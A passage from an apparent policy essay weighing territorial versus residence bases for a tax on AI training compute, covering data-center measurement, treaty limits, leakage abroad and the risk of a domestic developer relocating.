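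The OECD model treaty's ban on discriminating against foreign nationals would still apply, because it covers taxes of every kind, so A should not charge foreign developers more than its own. Other countries may also retaliate, even if the treaties don't otherwise cover the tax. When France and other countries taxed the revenue of large digital companies, the United States responded with trade investigations and threats of tariffs.

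### The case for a territorial base alone

Supporters of a purely territorial tax, such as Wyden's charge on data centers, can argue that it is easier to measure. A state can inspect a data center on its own soil, count the chips and get electricity records from the utility. It also doesn't need to know who owns the customer, which is an advantage because, as Tan notes, foreign users can hide behind shell companies or divide their training among several data centers.

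Even with access to the building, inspectors would have to separate AI from other uses of electricity, which Faivre and Cen point out is much harder than measuring the total. They would also have to distinguish training from inference. A compute threshold would bring back the need for foreign records, because a developer could stay under it in A by doing half of a run abroad. Without a threshold, the tax would also fall on ordinary companies that adapt an existing model to their own work, which Faivre and Cen fear would discourage useful training.

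A territorial base also treats companies operating in the same state equally. D and its foreign rival would pay the same rate on the same machines, as capital import neutrality requires. This is a good argument against a pure residence base, but a combined base with a single rate would also treat the two companies equally.

The argument about friction with other governments is stronger. Tan expects countries that host data centers to object if the United States makes those sites check their customers, because that would extend American authority over infrastructure on their soil. A residence tax would impose less on host countries, since A can bill D and demand D's own records at home. A credit would also let the host keep its share of the tax. Some friction would remain if A required foreign cloud companies to report on D's training.

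None of this makes up for leakage in a country whose developers can train elsewhere. A territorial base makes more sense for a host country with few developers of its own. Caijing reports that contracted data center capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor has grown from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. A territorial base would cover the frontier training done in Malaysia, nearly all of which a residence base would miss. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, according to Tan, which would keep many of them from leaving at once. If they did leave, Malaysia would lose the business as well as the tax.

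### The case for a residence base alone

If A taxed only by residence, nobody would have a tax reason to move computers, so A would keep the foreign rival as a customer for its data centers. A government that mainly wants to keep those data centers busy might reasonably leave out the territorial charge.

Taxing only resident developers would also be simpler if every country did it. Each training run would have one developer, so it would be taxed twice only if two countries claimed that developer as a resident. But most countries have no training tax, and China has little reason to adopt one to help its American rivals. Until that changes, exempting foreign developers leaves their training untaxed everywhere.

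The more serious weakness of a residence base alone is that D itself could leave. The whole $1 billion a year depends on the rules that keep D's parent resident. If a court struck down the anti-inversion rule or a foreign company bought D, A would lose all its tax on D's future training done outside the old company, even training in the same American buildings. With a territorial charge as well, A would keep collecting $0.6 billion a year until D moved the work. The charge would therefore be worth having as insurance against losing a domestic developer, even if it raised nothing from foreign ones.
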